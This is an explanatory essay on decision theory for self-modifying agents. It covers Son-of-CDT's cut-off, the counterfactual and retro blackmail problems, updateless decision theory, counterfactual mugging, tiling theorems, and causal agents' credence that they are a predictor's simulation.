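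The four-step case also assumes that nothing distinguishes the original from the copy. If the copy carried a label and the parent cared only about the original's payoff, the parent could do better than mutual cooperation by adopting a rule that makes unlabeled programs defect and labeled ones cooperate. The original would then get 3 and the copy nothing. This rule, too, would have to bind the copy at step 3, when the copy would have a strong reason to drop it.

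### Blackmail with old source code

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail problems to argue that the cut-off affects more than the dilemmas already under way at the time of the rewrite, because it also leaves the successor open to new threats.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty, who can perfectly predict an agent's actions from its source code, gets the system's code. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the system will pay.

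Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and therefore releases the virus. If a causal agent can rewrite itself before the researcher acquires its code, it will adopt a rule of refusing to pay. The researcher will then see that the agent would refuse and will not release the virus or demand payment, so the rewrite saves the agent $100 million.

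In Retro Blackmail, the virus would again cost each side $150 million and the price of stopping it is again $100 million, but the researcher now has a copy of the agent's *original* code. The agent gets a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher obtains that code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and has to allow for it in the forecast.

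An agent would do best to be a program that commits itself to refusing when it has the chance, because the researcher could work this out from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal agent evaluates the commitment with the researcher's forecast held fixed. If the instance of itself that the researcher is studying will commit to refusing, no virus is coming, and the agent's own commitment makes no difference. If that instance won't commit, the virus is coming, and the agent will lose $150 million if it has committed but $100 million if it hasn't. The causal agent therefore never gains from the commitment and may lose by it. This reasoning assumes that the agent knows it isn't the instance under study. Some attempts to extend causal reasoning drop that assumption.

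Let d be the agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus. The agent expects to lose $100d million without the commitment and $150d million with it, so it would pay up to $50d million to stop someone else from installing the commitment as a patch. When d is one half, the limit is $25 million. When the agent is certain that the virus is coming, the limit is $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent would be willing to pay $49 million. They note that the amount depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that its simulated counterpart avoids the patch, and that this probability can consistently be 1. An agent that pays $49 million to escape the patch and another $100 million to the blackmailer loses $149 million, $1 million less than the virus would have cost it.

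Under LDT, the agent would accept the patch, expecting the instance in the researcher's forecast to accept it too. The researcher would see this and send neither the virus nor the demand.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent would turn down the commitment even if offered it before the researcher stole the original code. Whenever the theft happens, the researcher will read that code, which no later rewrite can change. A version of CDT that chose whole policies instead of single acts would refuse to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pay in Retro Blackmail, because it would treat the forecast from the original code as the same under every policy.

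To exploit the weakness, a blackmailer has to rely on the old code alone. Suppose a different blackmailer first reads the successor's new code, sees that the successor pays people who forecast from old snapshots, and only then looks for a snapshot. That blackmailer's decision is an effect of the rewrite. At the time of the rewrite, the parent could have prevented the threat by adopting a rule of refusing, so Son-of-CDT refuses.

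Anyone who holds the original code can still create a dilemma of the old kind at any time, so the successor may lose on new problems as well as those already in progress. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers can't leave decision theory to an intelligent, self-improving system that starts out with CDT. The system would not correct this fault, because the correction is a loss by CDT's standards.

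### Which correlations fall inside the cut-off

Arbital states the boundary in causal terms: Son-of-CDT acts as if it controls only those things that are logically correlated with its acts and also causally downstream of its creation. To apply this to a particular case, imagine the rewrite going differently, keep everything that the rewrite doesn't cause as it was, and see whether the other party would behave differently. The successor counts the correlation only to the extent that it would. For self-regarding programs, this gives the following results:

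| Other party | Would a different rewrite change its behaviour? | What Son-of-CDT does |
|---|---|---|
| **Fork made after the rewrite** | Yes, because it inherits whatever rule the parent adopted | Cooperates |
| **Fork made before the rewrite, which then rewrites itself in the same way** | No | Defects |
| **Predictor that inspects the new code** | Yes | Takes one box |
| **Predictor that works only from an old snapshot** | No, however accurate it is | Takes both boxes |
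| **Distant copy with no causal link to the rewrite** | No | Defects |
| **Fork of a later successor** | Yes, because the rule reached it through the rewrite | Cooperates |

Clock time is a good guide to the cut-off in simple cases, since causes come before their effects. Everything that happened before the rewrite is therefore outside the cut-off, but so is much of what happens afterwards.

Suppose the program rewrites itself at 7am, and at noon an engineer restores a copy from a backup made at 6am. The restored copy still follows CDT, and it will rewrite itself as the original did if it gets the chance. If the two meet after that, each treats the other's choice as fixed and defects, even though they reached rules of the same form by the same reasoning. If the backup had been made at 8am, they would have cooperated.

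The distant copy is a similar case. Programmers in another solar system might write the same algorithm years after the rewrite without ever hearing of it. Their program's choices would match the successor's whenever the two were in the same position, but no rewrite on Earth would have changed what those programmers wrote. Son-of-CDT therefore defects against their program. It would also defect against a copy on a probe that left before 7am and has been out of reach of any signal since.

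The successor can also cooperate with a program that split off before the 7am rewrite. If a program that split off at 6am overwrites itself at 8am with code taken from the successor, its behaviour from then on is an effect of the rewrite, so the successor cooperates with it.

The test also distinguishes between predictors with identical results. Suppose two predictors both forecast from a 6am snapshot and have never been wrong. One fills its box and leaves. The other first compares its forecast with the successor's current code and would change the forecast if it found a mismatch. It never finds one, but if the parent had rewritten itself differently, the comparison would have revealed this and the forecast would have changed. Son-of-CDT therefore takes one box from the predictor that checks and both boxes from the other.

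A party that acts after the rewrite but can't detect it is outside the cut-off too, and this can make a careless rewrite expensive. Yudkowsky discusses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which one player, Row, moves first and the other, Column, replies. Row can either trust Column or play safe, and Column can then hold back or take advantage. The payoffs, with Row's first, are:

| | Column holds back | Column takes advantage |
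|---|---|---|
| **Row trusts** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays safe** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gets more by taking advantage of Row than by holding back, whatever Row has done. Row knows this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column rewrites itself to hold back and Row can see the new code, Row trusts it and Column gets 3. If Row can't see the code, Row still plays safe and Column gets 1, its worst result. Yudkowsky notes that a better rule for Column is to hold back if Row trusts it and take advantage otherwise. Column then still gets 3 if Row can see the code, and gets 2 if Row can't.

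A causal agent with several chances to rewrite itself has reason to take the earliest. Any scan or fork that happens while it delays will fall before the cut-off for its successor and all later ones. With the figures above, delaying the rewrite until just after a predictor's scan costs the agent $979,000 in that game.

This boundary depends on assumptions about what a rewrite can affect. CDT includes them, because do(adopt r) leaves everything that isn't an effect of the rewrite unchanged. A formal theory of self-modification doesn't have to include them. *Understanding Trust*, a later formal paper on agents that can modify themselves, avoids any explicit treatment of time or causality. In its framework, the assumption that a modification affects only the agent's future is part of the setup of a particular decision problem.

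### Why not build a full LDT agent?

One objection is that a causal parent should go further and hand control to an agent that follows LDT without any cut-off. Suppose the parent wants as many paperclips as possible and is choosing between Son-of-CDT and a full LDT agent with the same goal. LDT agents usually leave old-scan games with a million dollars and Son-of-CDT agents with a thousand, and a richer agent can make more paperclips. The parent can cause an LDT agent to exist, so by this argument CDT, which recommends whatever causes the most paperclips, must recommend building one.

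The mistake in the objection is to assume that an LDT agent built by this parent would do as well as LDT agents usually do. LDT agents do well in old-scan games because the predictor scanned an earlier version of the program and found signs that it would later take one box. The predictor that scanned a causal parent found signs that it would take both, and probably left the opaque box empty. Building an LDT agent now will not fill that box, so the new agent will leave $1,000 behind and most likely get nothing. A parent that chose LDT because programs that choose it tend to find full boxes would be treating its choice as evidence about the past, and so would not be following CDT.

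The objection is sound if the predictor responds to the successor. For example, launching a new agent might prompt the predictor to examine it and refill the boxes accordingly. An LDT successor would then cause the million to be there. Son-of-CDT would too, because the correlation would fall inside its cut-off and it would also take one box. If every predictor and copy the successor meets responds to the new code, the two rules always make the same choices, and a causal parent has no reason to prefer either.

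In some situations, a causal parent would strictly prefer LDT. The parent may be unable to write the exception for old correlations, or may find it too expensive. If it must then choose between plain CDT and plain LDT, LDT earns $978,000 more across the two games above. If it can write the exception at some cost, doing so is worthwhile only if the cost is less than $1,000 for each old-scan game the successor will play. A parent that expects nobody to hold an old snapshot has no use for the exception.

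Somebody may also read the new code and react to the exception. A trading partner, for example, might deal only with programs that would cooperate with their older forks. If the trade is worth more to the parent than the units its successor would gain by defecting against those forks, the parent should leave the exception out. It would do so because the rewrite causes the partner to trade, and it would still expect nothing in return from the older forks.

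### When others reward the rule itself

Son-of-CDT can be described as LDT on one side of the rewrite and CDT on the other only if other parties respond to what the successor would do, not to how it decides. This condition is much the same as the restriction to "fair" problems, and Yudkowsky calls dilemmas that meet it "decision-determined". In other dilemmas, a causal agent may have reason to adopt a quite different rule.

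Yudkowsky's example is a harsher version of the case in which a predictor rewards agents that choose alphabetically. A superintelligence that can monitor the agent's reasoning will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without weighing consequences. An agent with access to its own source code can save her by adding an exception to its usual algorithm. The exception applies only to a choice between two labelled boxes made between 7am and 8am on July 3rd, 2109.

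A one-hour exception barely changes the rule, but other threats or rewards could call for any change, so CDT alone doesn't determine the successor. The choice also depends on the parent's beliefs about which parties its successor will meet and what they respond to. Yudkowsky argues only that a causal agent would imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. He also allows that a causal agent expecting Newcomb's problem might prefer some third algorithm to both its present one and a version with an exception for that problem.

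A reader replied to the post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* with an example in which nobody deliberately rewards a particular decision rule. Two of three programs, chosen at random, play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Two of the three programs use timeless decision theory and can't modify themselves. A designer submits the third, and the other two can read its code, but no program knows which opponent it is facing.

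If the designer submits a CDT program, it will defect. Each timeless program that plays is then equally likely to face the other timeless program or the CDT program. The two timeless programs make the same choice. Cooperating gets each of them 5 against the other and 0 against the CDT program, for an expected payoff of 2.5, while defecting gets 1 against either opponent. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6 whenever it plays. A timeless program in its place would have cooperated and got 5. The designer should submit a CDT program even if the designer follows timeless decision theory. The other programs read the submitted code, so both theories assign the same consequences to the submission.

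Yudkowsky answered that this game is outside the class of problems he had in mind, because the timeless programs respond to how the submitted program's choice depends on theirs as well as to the choice itself. He also asked what would happen if they defected unconditionally whenever somebody submitted a CDT program, to give designers a reason to submit a timeless one. A submitted CDT program would then get 1 and a submitted timeless program 5. He considered it an open problem which side gets to settle its policy first in such a contest. A causal parent that knew the other programs' policy could treat their response as an effect of the code it submits. It would submit a CDT program against programs that tolerate defection and a timeless program against programs that punish it.

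## 2009 to 2025: updateless rules and agents that gain computing power

In 2009, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent should have no need to rewrite its decision rule, because it already acts as it would have committed itself to act. UDT differs from CDT in two ways. The agent evaluates its options using the beliefs it held before its observations came in, and it counts the logical effects of its choice wherever its algorithm runs. Only the second change removes CDT's cut-off.

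### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program with source code S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. Any other program that calls S with input X will also receive Y. So will a program that calls a different subroutine whose outputs always match those of S. A subroutine may also match S only in part, by returning just the first bit of S's output or by agreeing with S on only some inputs. Dai calls all that follows from Y in these ways its "logical consequences".

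He treats the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent that doesn't know which program describes its universe considers a list of candidates and returns the output with the highest value:

V(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a set of histories, one for each candidate program. U(E) is the value of E, and P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y on input X. To estimate these probabilities, the agent uses what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He doesn't say how it would work, and he lists reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

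When the agent's observations contradict a candidate program, the agent doesn't set that program's probability to zero. It can ignore a program that never calls S with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on the output, since the agent's choice makes no difference there. This often leads to the same behaviour as ordinary updating. In one of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The best outputs are 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two, the same as if the agent had updated on each draw.

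Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses an output for one input at a time. This can fail when instances of the agent need to coordinate. In an example from *Understanding Trust*, an agent presses a red or a green button and loses its memory of doing so. It then hears that this is its second turn and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If the agent thinks its other press will be red with probability r, pressing red is worth 5r and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red if r is above two thirds, even though pressing green twice would pay double. In 2010, Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once.

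### Earlier beliefs don't change old scans

A CDT agent that starts choosing whole policies by its earlier beliefs, but still counts only what each policy causes, follows updateless CDT. Using those earlier beliefs may mean setting aside the knowledge that somebody has scanned its old code, but the policy still doesn't cause that scan.

Updateless CDT therefore still pays in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from its original code. An agent that also accounts for logical dependence expects the virus only if its policy is to pay, so it refuses.

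An agent can also take logical dependence into account while still updating on what it sees, as in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. A case in which such an agent already knows it has lost helps show what it misses.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, published such a case in 2009, called "counterfactual mugging". A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid the $100 after heads, and pays the agent $10,000 only if the prediction is yes. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

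If Omega is never wrong, Dai's amounts make a policy of paying worth half of −$100 plus half of $10,000, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing worth nothing. If Omega is right with probability a, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a), so paying is the better policy whenever a is above 0.505. But once the agent has seen heads and updated, it assigns no probability to the $10,000, so paying just loses $100. CDT and EDT agents refuse, while a UDT agent pays.

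The two departures from CDT give four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Pays Omega after heads, if Omega examined the agent after it fixed its policy | Takes one box when the predictor has only a scan from before then |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | No | No |
| **Updateless CDT** | Yes | No |
| **Timeless decision theory (logical dependence, with updating)** | No | Yes |
| **UDT** | Yes | Yes |

A causal parent that rewrites itself ends up as updateless CDT. Counterfactual mugging shows that the new rule depends on what the parent knows at the time of the rewrite, as well as on which correlations the rewrite can affect. Suppose the coin has already landed, but the parent doesn't know the result and Omega has yet to examine the new code. A rule of paying is still worth $4,950 to the parent, so it adopts one. If the parent already knows that the coin landed heads, it adopts a rule of refusing. The parent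 adopts a rule of paying whenever it doesn't know the result and the rewrite can still affect Omega's prediction, regardless of when Omega tossed the coin.

A reader made a related point in reply to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, by Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents. The reader argued that if an agent can modify itself today so that it will pay Omega tomorrow, it should do so, by ordinary expected utility. The reader inferred that a consistent agent must be fully updateless, and that theories without this property aren't worth studying because a self-modifying system will soon abandon them. The argument works for coins whose result the agent doesn't yet know. But it gives no reason for an agent that has already seen heads to modify itself to pay, so it supports being updateless only from the time of the self-modification onwards.

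### Who receives the gain

Demski calls a case "all-upside" if being updateless benefits the agent that chooses, and "mixed-upside" if it benefits only other versions of that agent.

His all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, the agent can run the predictor's code and learn its forecast. If the agent uses this knowledge, it will take both boxes whatever the forecast is. Even a weak predictor can predict this, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that chooses one box without using the forecast gets $1,000,000, so the agent actually facing the boxes is better off.

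In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays $100 gets nothing back. The reward goes to a version of the agent that saw tails, which the paying agent no longer believes exists. Whether paying is a good policy depends on the probability the agent gave to tails before it saw the coin.

One reader objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both cases. The reader said the cases differ because an agent that was going to take one box would not have faced an empty box, whereas the agent that saw heads would have seen heads whether or not it pays. Demski agreed, and redescribed an all-upside choice as one that rules out some possibilities in a way that is certainly an improvement. A mixed-upside choice is a gamble whose value depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it started with.

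*Understanding Trust* uses stakes of $10 and $100, so paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In one variation, Omega's coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and Omega tosses it several times in front of the agent before the toss that counts. After ten heads in ten tosses, the probability of another head is 11/12. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, a policy of paying loses about 83 cents on average, so UDT 1.1 refuses.

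In another version, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all possible results of the demonstration tosses. Paying after ten heads then raises the chance of a prize in cases where the tosses came out differently, so UDT 1.1 pays regardless of the results it has seen. It therefore ignores evidence only when Omega's prediction doesn't depend on that evidence.

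### A program chosen by a weaker version of the agent

Sticking to earlier beliefs is harder when new information comes from calculation. Scott Garrabrant, who helped devise logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, gave the example of the millionth digit of π. A UDT agent should choose its policy without using the digit, but it may calculate the digit while working out which policy is best.

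Garrabrant's solution was to let a version of the agent with very little computing power choose the policy. This version uses whatever it can calculate itself. For harder calculations, it decides in advance how the agent should respond to each possible result. These responses amount to a program that does the calculations and acts on the results, so the weaker version is choosing which program the agent will run once it has more computing power.

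Any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself is in this position. The stronger agent is the weaker one's successor, and it is updateless because it follows a policy that the weaker one chose before the calculations were done. Garrabrant concluded that, for such an agent, the updateless version of a decision theory is the same as the "Son of" that theory.

Suppose Omega uses the digit of π instead of the coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit. A weak agent that considers even and odd equally likely will choose a program that pays. The stronger agent later finds that the digit is even, and its program still hands over the $100. A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* noted that the same method works for an ordinary bet on the digit,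 where the weak agent would choose a program that calculates the digit before betting. In both cases, the weak agent decides how its successor will use its knowledge of the digit.

Garrabrant's equivalence does not specify which decision theory the weak agent uses to compare programs. If it uses CDT, it will treat forecasts based on its old code as fixed, and its successor will have the usual cut-off. Garrabrant thought people generally took UDT to use EDT for this step. It is less clear that the equivalence holds for a parent that uses EDT, because its choice of program is also evidence about what similar parents choose.

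Garrabrant himself found successor rules unsatisfying. They are opaque, because predicting what an agent will do means working out which agent it will build and then what that less familiar agent will do. They are also unmotivated, since someone with a good reason to favour Son-of-CDT would probably not describe it as the successor of another rule.

A reader replied that anyone who trusts an agent's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that anyone who doesn't trust them already has a problem. The reply is right that the successor needs no separate justification if the parent's theory is sound. But a designer might trust CDT with everyday choices and still object to a successor that pays every blackmailer who holds an old snapshot. In that case, the rewrite exposes a fault in how CDT values rules that its everyday choices might never have revealed.

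Another reader objected to the cut-off itself, because an agent that rewrites itself to preserve its values still ignores possibilities that don't lie in the future of the rewrite. This reader suggested giving all versions of an agent one fixed definition of what is valuable, broad enough to apply in any situation, and letting their different decision procedures cooperate as unrelated agents would. Dai asked how anyone knew that unrelated agents could cooperate so widely. The reader admitted being confused about how to define such values.

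### How long to think before choosing a policy

Dai considered Garrabrant's proposal the obvious next step for UDT and had suggested something similar in 2011. He also thought it was a problem that somebody has to decide how much computation the weak agent gets.

If an agent does too little computation before choosing a policy, its estimates of mathematical probabilities may be so poor that it chooses a terrible one. A logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything, and it corrects them as it runs, so a policy based on its earliest beliefs would be close to arbitrary. An agent that does too much computation before choosing may learn facts that weaken its position when bargaining with agents it can predict.

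Suppose two programs have to divide $100. Each demands a share, and neither gets anything if the demands total more than $100. One program settles its policy after very little computation and will demand $80 whatever the other does. The other computes for longer before settling its policy and predicts this demand, so its best response is to demand $20. If it had first committed to accepting no less than half, and the other program had taken that into account, it might have received $50.

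Each builder therefore has a reason to give its program less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that the program commits first and its rivals have to adapt to it. Dai feared a damaging arms race. If both programs in the example commit to demanding $80, both get nothing. A causal agent already had a reason to rewrite itself before anyone scanned it, but a builder in Dai's race wants its program to commit after less reasoning than its rivals. A program switched on later can still commit first if it settles its policy after fewer calculations and its rival reasons far enough to discover that policy.

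Dai said he didn't know how to avoid the race. Garrabrant planned to leave the amount of computation as an adjustable setting and to prove that the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if the setting is high enough. He acknowledged that this would not solve Dai's problem, though it might show what a solution would achieve.

Even without rivals, it is hard to say how much reasoning the weak agent should do before deciding on its policy. Omega might ask for money depending on whether a very large number is prime. Demski asks how many of the known shortcuts for testing primes an agent should use first. An agent that uses none may not understand the problem well enough to choose sensibly, but one that uses them all may learn the answer and refuse to pay.

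A participant in that discussion built a small model in which the agent searches for short proofs, Omega searches for medium-length ones, and only a long proof can reveal how the mathematical "coin" falls. The agent pays, but for a poor reason. It can prove what follows if it pays but not what would follow if it refused, because it can't prove that Omega's search won't reveal how the coin falls. Demski answered that an agent using probabilities could reasonably guess that a calculation is hard, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography. The participant accepted that logical induction might solve this problem, which left the question of when to stop thinking.

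Whether paying Omega is profitable also depends on how Omega chooses the statement. Suppose Omega offers a large reward if the second prime number is 4, and asks for a dollar because it isn't. If Omega deliberately picks false statements, a policy of paying only loses money. If it is equally likely to pick true and false statements, paying may be part of a profitable policy, even though the agent can see at once that this statement is false.

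LessWrong's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which the agent changes some of its initial probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. This lets it recover from a bad starting point, but each change may also give it a reason to abandon a policy it previously wanted to keep.

### When a rule preserves itself

It seems obvious that a UDT agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, since it already follows the policy it would have committed itself to. But according to Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, nobody had published a proof of this before their *Understanding Trust* (March 2025).

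They say that one agent "trusts" another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them, so they repeat through time like tiles across a floor. Both definitions depend on which modifications are available. *Seeking Collaborators*, in which Demski invited others to work on the problem, describes the two parties as a predecessor and a successor.

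Earlier research on tiling concerned agents that must prove that an action meets some standard before taking it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, creates an obstacle for these agents. If such an agent accepted in general that whatever its successor proves is true, and the successor used the same proof system, the agent could prove any statement, including false ones. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that such agents preserve their own rules.

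Demski, Hsia and Rapoport represent a rewrite as an action that fixes what the agent will do on certain later observations. For every policy that includes rewrites, they define an "effective policy" that produces the same outward behaviour without rewrites. For example, a robot that changes its circuits with a soldering iron has a counterpart that only pretends to use the iron and then behaves the same way. They assume that an agent's expected utility depends only on this outward behaviour, which is their version of the restriction to "fair" problems.

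Under this assumption, the proof for UDT 1.1 shows that every policy with rewrites has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no rewrites, so no policy with rewrites can be strictly better than all the others. The authors find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later version of itself. They want results that satisfy the "Vingean principle", which requires an agent to be able to trust a successor whose particular choices it can't predict.

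UDT 1.0 is more promising because it makes each choice separately, but it can also have a reason to rewrite itself. In the two-button example, an agent that expects its other press to be red might gain by forcing both presses to be green. A simple proof rules out such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's acts also looks at least as good as the agent's own act. The paper objects that the agent then trusts itself only because the proof assumes it believes its decisions are good.

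Their main theorem replaces this with five narrower assumptions:

- Each rewrite fixes the agent's act on exactly one other observation and can't force a further rewrite.
- Rewriting has the same expected utility as pretending to rewrite and already having the act in question in one's policy.
- The agent expects "whichever later act turns out best" to be worth at least as much as the best specific act it can consider now.
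- The later act that looks best by itself is also the one that fits best with the agent's best present act.
- The agent knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose.

The proof begins with the value of a rewrite. By the fairness assumption, this equals the value of pretending to rewrite while already having the forced act in the policy. That can't exceed the value of the best available pair of acts, one for now and one for later. Because the agent has faith in its later maximizing, it can replace the specific later act with the description "whichever turns out best". It already knows that it will choose in this way, so the description adds nothing, and only the choice of its present act remains:

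E(u | rewrite now) ≤ max E(u | ordinary act now)

The theorem shows that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers rewriting itself to leaving its code alone, but it may be indifferent between the two.

The fairness assumptions also rule out a causal parent's cut-off, because they treat rewriting oneself into a one-boxer as worth exactly as much as having been one already. A causal parent denies this in a game based on an old scan, since the rewrite can't put a million in the box. The authors calculate expected utility by conditioning on the policy, as in EDT, and say that they left out causal notions to stay faithful to UDT. Their theorems show that this way of valuing policies supports itself in fair problems, but don't give a causal parent any reason to adopt it.

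The authors acknowledge that their assumptions are demanding. They compare trusting that one will maximize later to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They also point out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent rewrite was a good idea, because its effects never end. For agents with limited computing power, they offer only conjectures. One difficulty is that such an agent's "observations" include every change in its beliefs as it thinks, and a complete list of those beliefs is too large for the agent to have opinions about. Demski had earlier worked with Martín Soto on a version of UDT for these agents, but the authors judge that it wasn't very good, and it produced no tiling theorem.

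### Later results

Demski followed this with *Communication & Trust* (2025), which his *Understanding Trust Project Update* from January 2026 describes as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat rewriting as a special kind of action that always works as intended. In the new paper, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent assigns a probability to this. That is closer to how a physical machine works, since it could damage its own program by accident.

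An unsigned and unreviewed draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to weaken the assumption about later maximizing. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by up to an amount ε, and argues that the error carries through the proof without growing:

E(u | rewrite now) ≤ max E(u | ordinary act now) + ε

The draft then claims that, for an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average error approaches zero. The main version of this claim still depends on assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations relate to each other. Even if the proofs are correct, the average can approach zero while the agent still makes occasional large errors, provided they become rare enough. That may be acceptable for ordinary decisions, but a single such error could lead an agent to replace its decision rule permanently.

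*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) concerns agents that check a proposed modification before accepting it. It uses programs that refer to their own descriptions to identify a failure of this check that no better measure of quality can remove. Its remedy is to restrict the agent to a finite set of proposals and a bounded evaluation of each.

Demski has turned from perfecting UDT to asking when agents that do update should trust each other. His profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, describes a model for studying this question with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI.

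## 2006 to 2024: attempts to extend causal reasoning to earlier copies

A causal agent that rewrites itself ignores every scan and fork made before the rewrite, because the rewrite cannot affect them. The commenter dxu, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, thinks such an agent's initial beliefs are too poor for self-modification to fix the problem. If the beliefs are the problem, a causalist might be able to correct them and keep CDT's formula. One proposal changes the agent's beliefs about which instance of itself it is, and another changes its model of what caused the forecast.

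### An agent that may be the simulation

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by running the agent's program and watching what it does. The simulated instance sees two boxes just as the real one does, so neither can tell which it is. If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. If it is real, taking one box just costs it $1,000. Let q be its credence, or degree of belief, that it is the simulation, and suppose it cares about the money that the real agent takes home. CDT then values one-boxing above two-boxing by

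1,000,000q − 1,000(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above roughly one in a thousand. When q is one half, one-boxing is ahead by $499,500.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit the simulation argument to several earlier writers, among them Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006. They distinguish it from the view, held by Drescher (2006) in *Good and Real* and by LDT's proponents, that a choice influences both the act and the prediction. In the simulation argument, the agent influences only one of them and doesn't know which.

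The argument also covers scans taken before the program rewrites itself. A predictor with a 6am snapshot can predict what the program will do at noon by running the snapshot forward, including the simulated program's rewrite at 7am. A program about to rewrite itself may therefore be the instance inside the predictor, in which case its rewrite will cause the forecast. If it assigns this a probability above one in a thousand and cares about the real payoff, it has a causal reason to adopt a one-boxing rule even for games based on old scans.

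### Retro Blackmail with an uncertain agent

In Retro Blackmail, where the researcher forecasts from the agent's original code, the causal agent turned down a commitment to refuse payment because it was sure that it wasn't the instance under study. Suppose it now gives credence q to being that instance, and expects the other instance to stay unmodified and pay. If the agent is the simulation, committing itself stops the researcher from releasing the virus and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, the virus is coming anyway, and the commitment makes it lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The commitment therefore pays when

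100q > 50(1 − q)

which means when q is above one third. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be either instance, the commitment is worth $25 million. The threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because the possible loss is half the possible gain, not a thousandth of it.

The answer changes if the agent expects the other instance to commit as well. If it is the simulation, committing saves the real agent the full $150 million. If it is the real agent, committing loses nothing, because no virus will come. Committing is therefore worthwhile for any q above zero. An agent with a q of 0.2 can consistently commit if it expects the other instance to commit, or decline if it expects the other to decline, so causal reasoning allows the better outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

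### How likely is it to be the simulation?

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it first tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent's situation resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't tell the awakenings apart.

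Philosophers disagree about the right credences in such cases. "Halfers" reason that the agent would face the boxes whichever way the coin fell, so facing them is no evidence about the coin. They give tails a probability of one half and split it evenly between the two instances that tails produces, so q is one quarter. "Thirders" count the instances that the agent could be: a real one after heads, a real one after tails, and a simulated one after tails. They consider all three equally likely, so q is one third.

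With $1,000 in the clear box, both groups take one box. If the clear box holds $400,000 instead, one-boxing is worth $750,000 when judged in advance, and two-boxing is worth $650,000. A causal thirder calculates that one-boxing gains a third of $1,000,000 and loses two thirds of $400,000, for a net gain of about $67,000. A causal halfer calculates that one-boxing gains $250,000 and loses $300,000, and so takes both boxes. The thirder switches to two-boxing when the clear box holds more than $500,000, which is also where two-boxing becomes the better policy in advance. The halfer switches at about $333,000.

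Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved in 1997 that this agreement holds whenever all the correlated parties are exact copies. If an agent's policy shifts slightly towards some act, it shifts at every instance. The total effect on the payoff is the sum of the effects at each instance, weighted by how often the agent can expect that instance to occur. Thirding gives the instances the same relative weights. If a policy is the best one to choose in advance, no small change to it increases the total, so a causal thirder who expects to follow it expects no gain from acting differently.

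### Predictors that do not simulate

Many predictors reason about an agent without running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction. If only behaviour and function determine which things an agent might be, an accurate prediction could count as an instance of the agent. They then ask how far such beliefs can make CDT agree with the policy that was best in advance.

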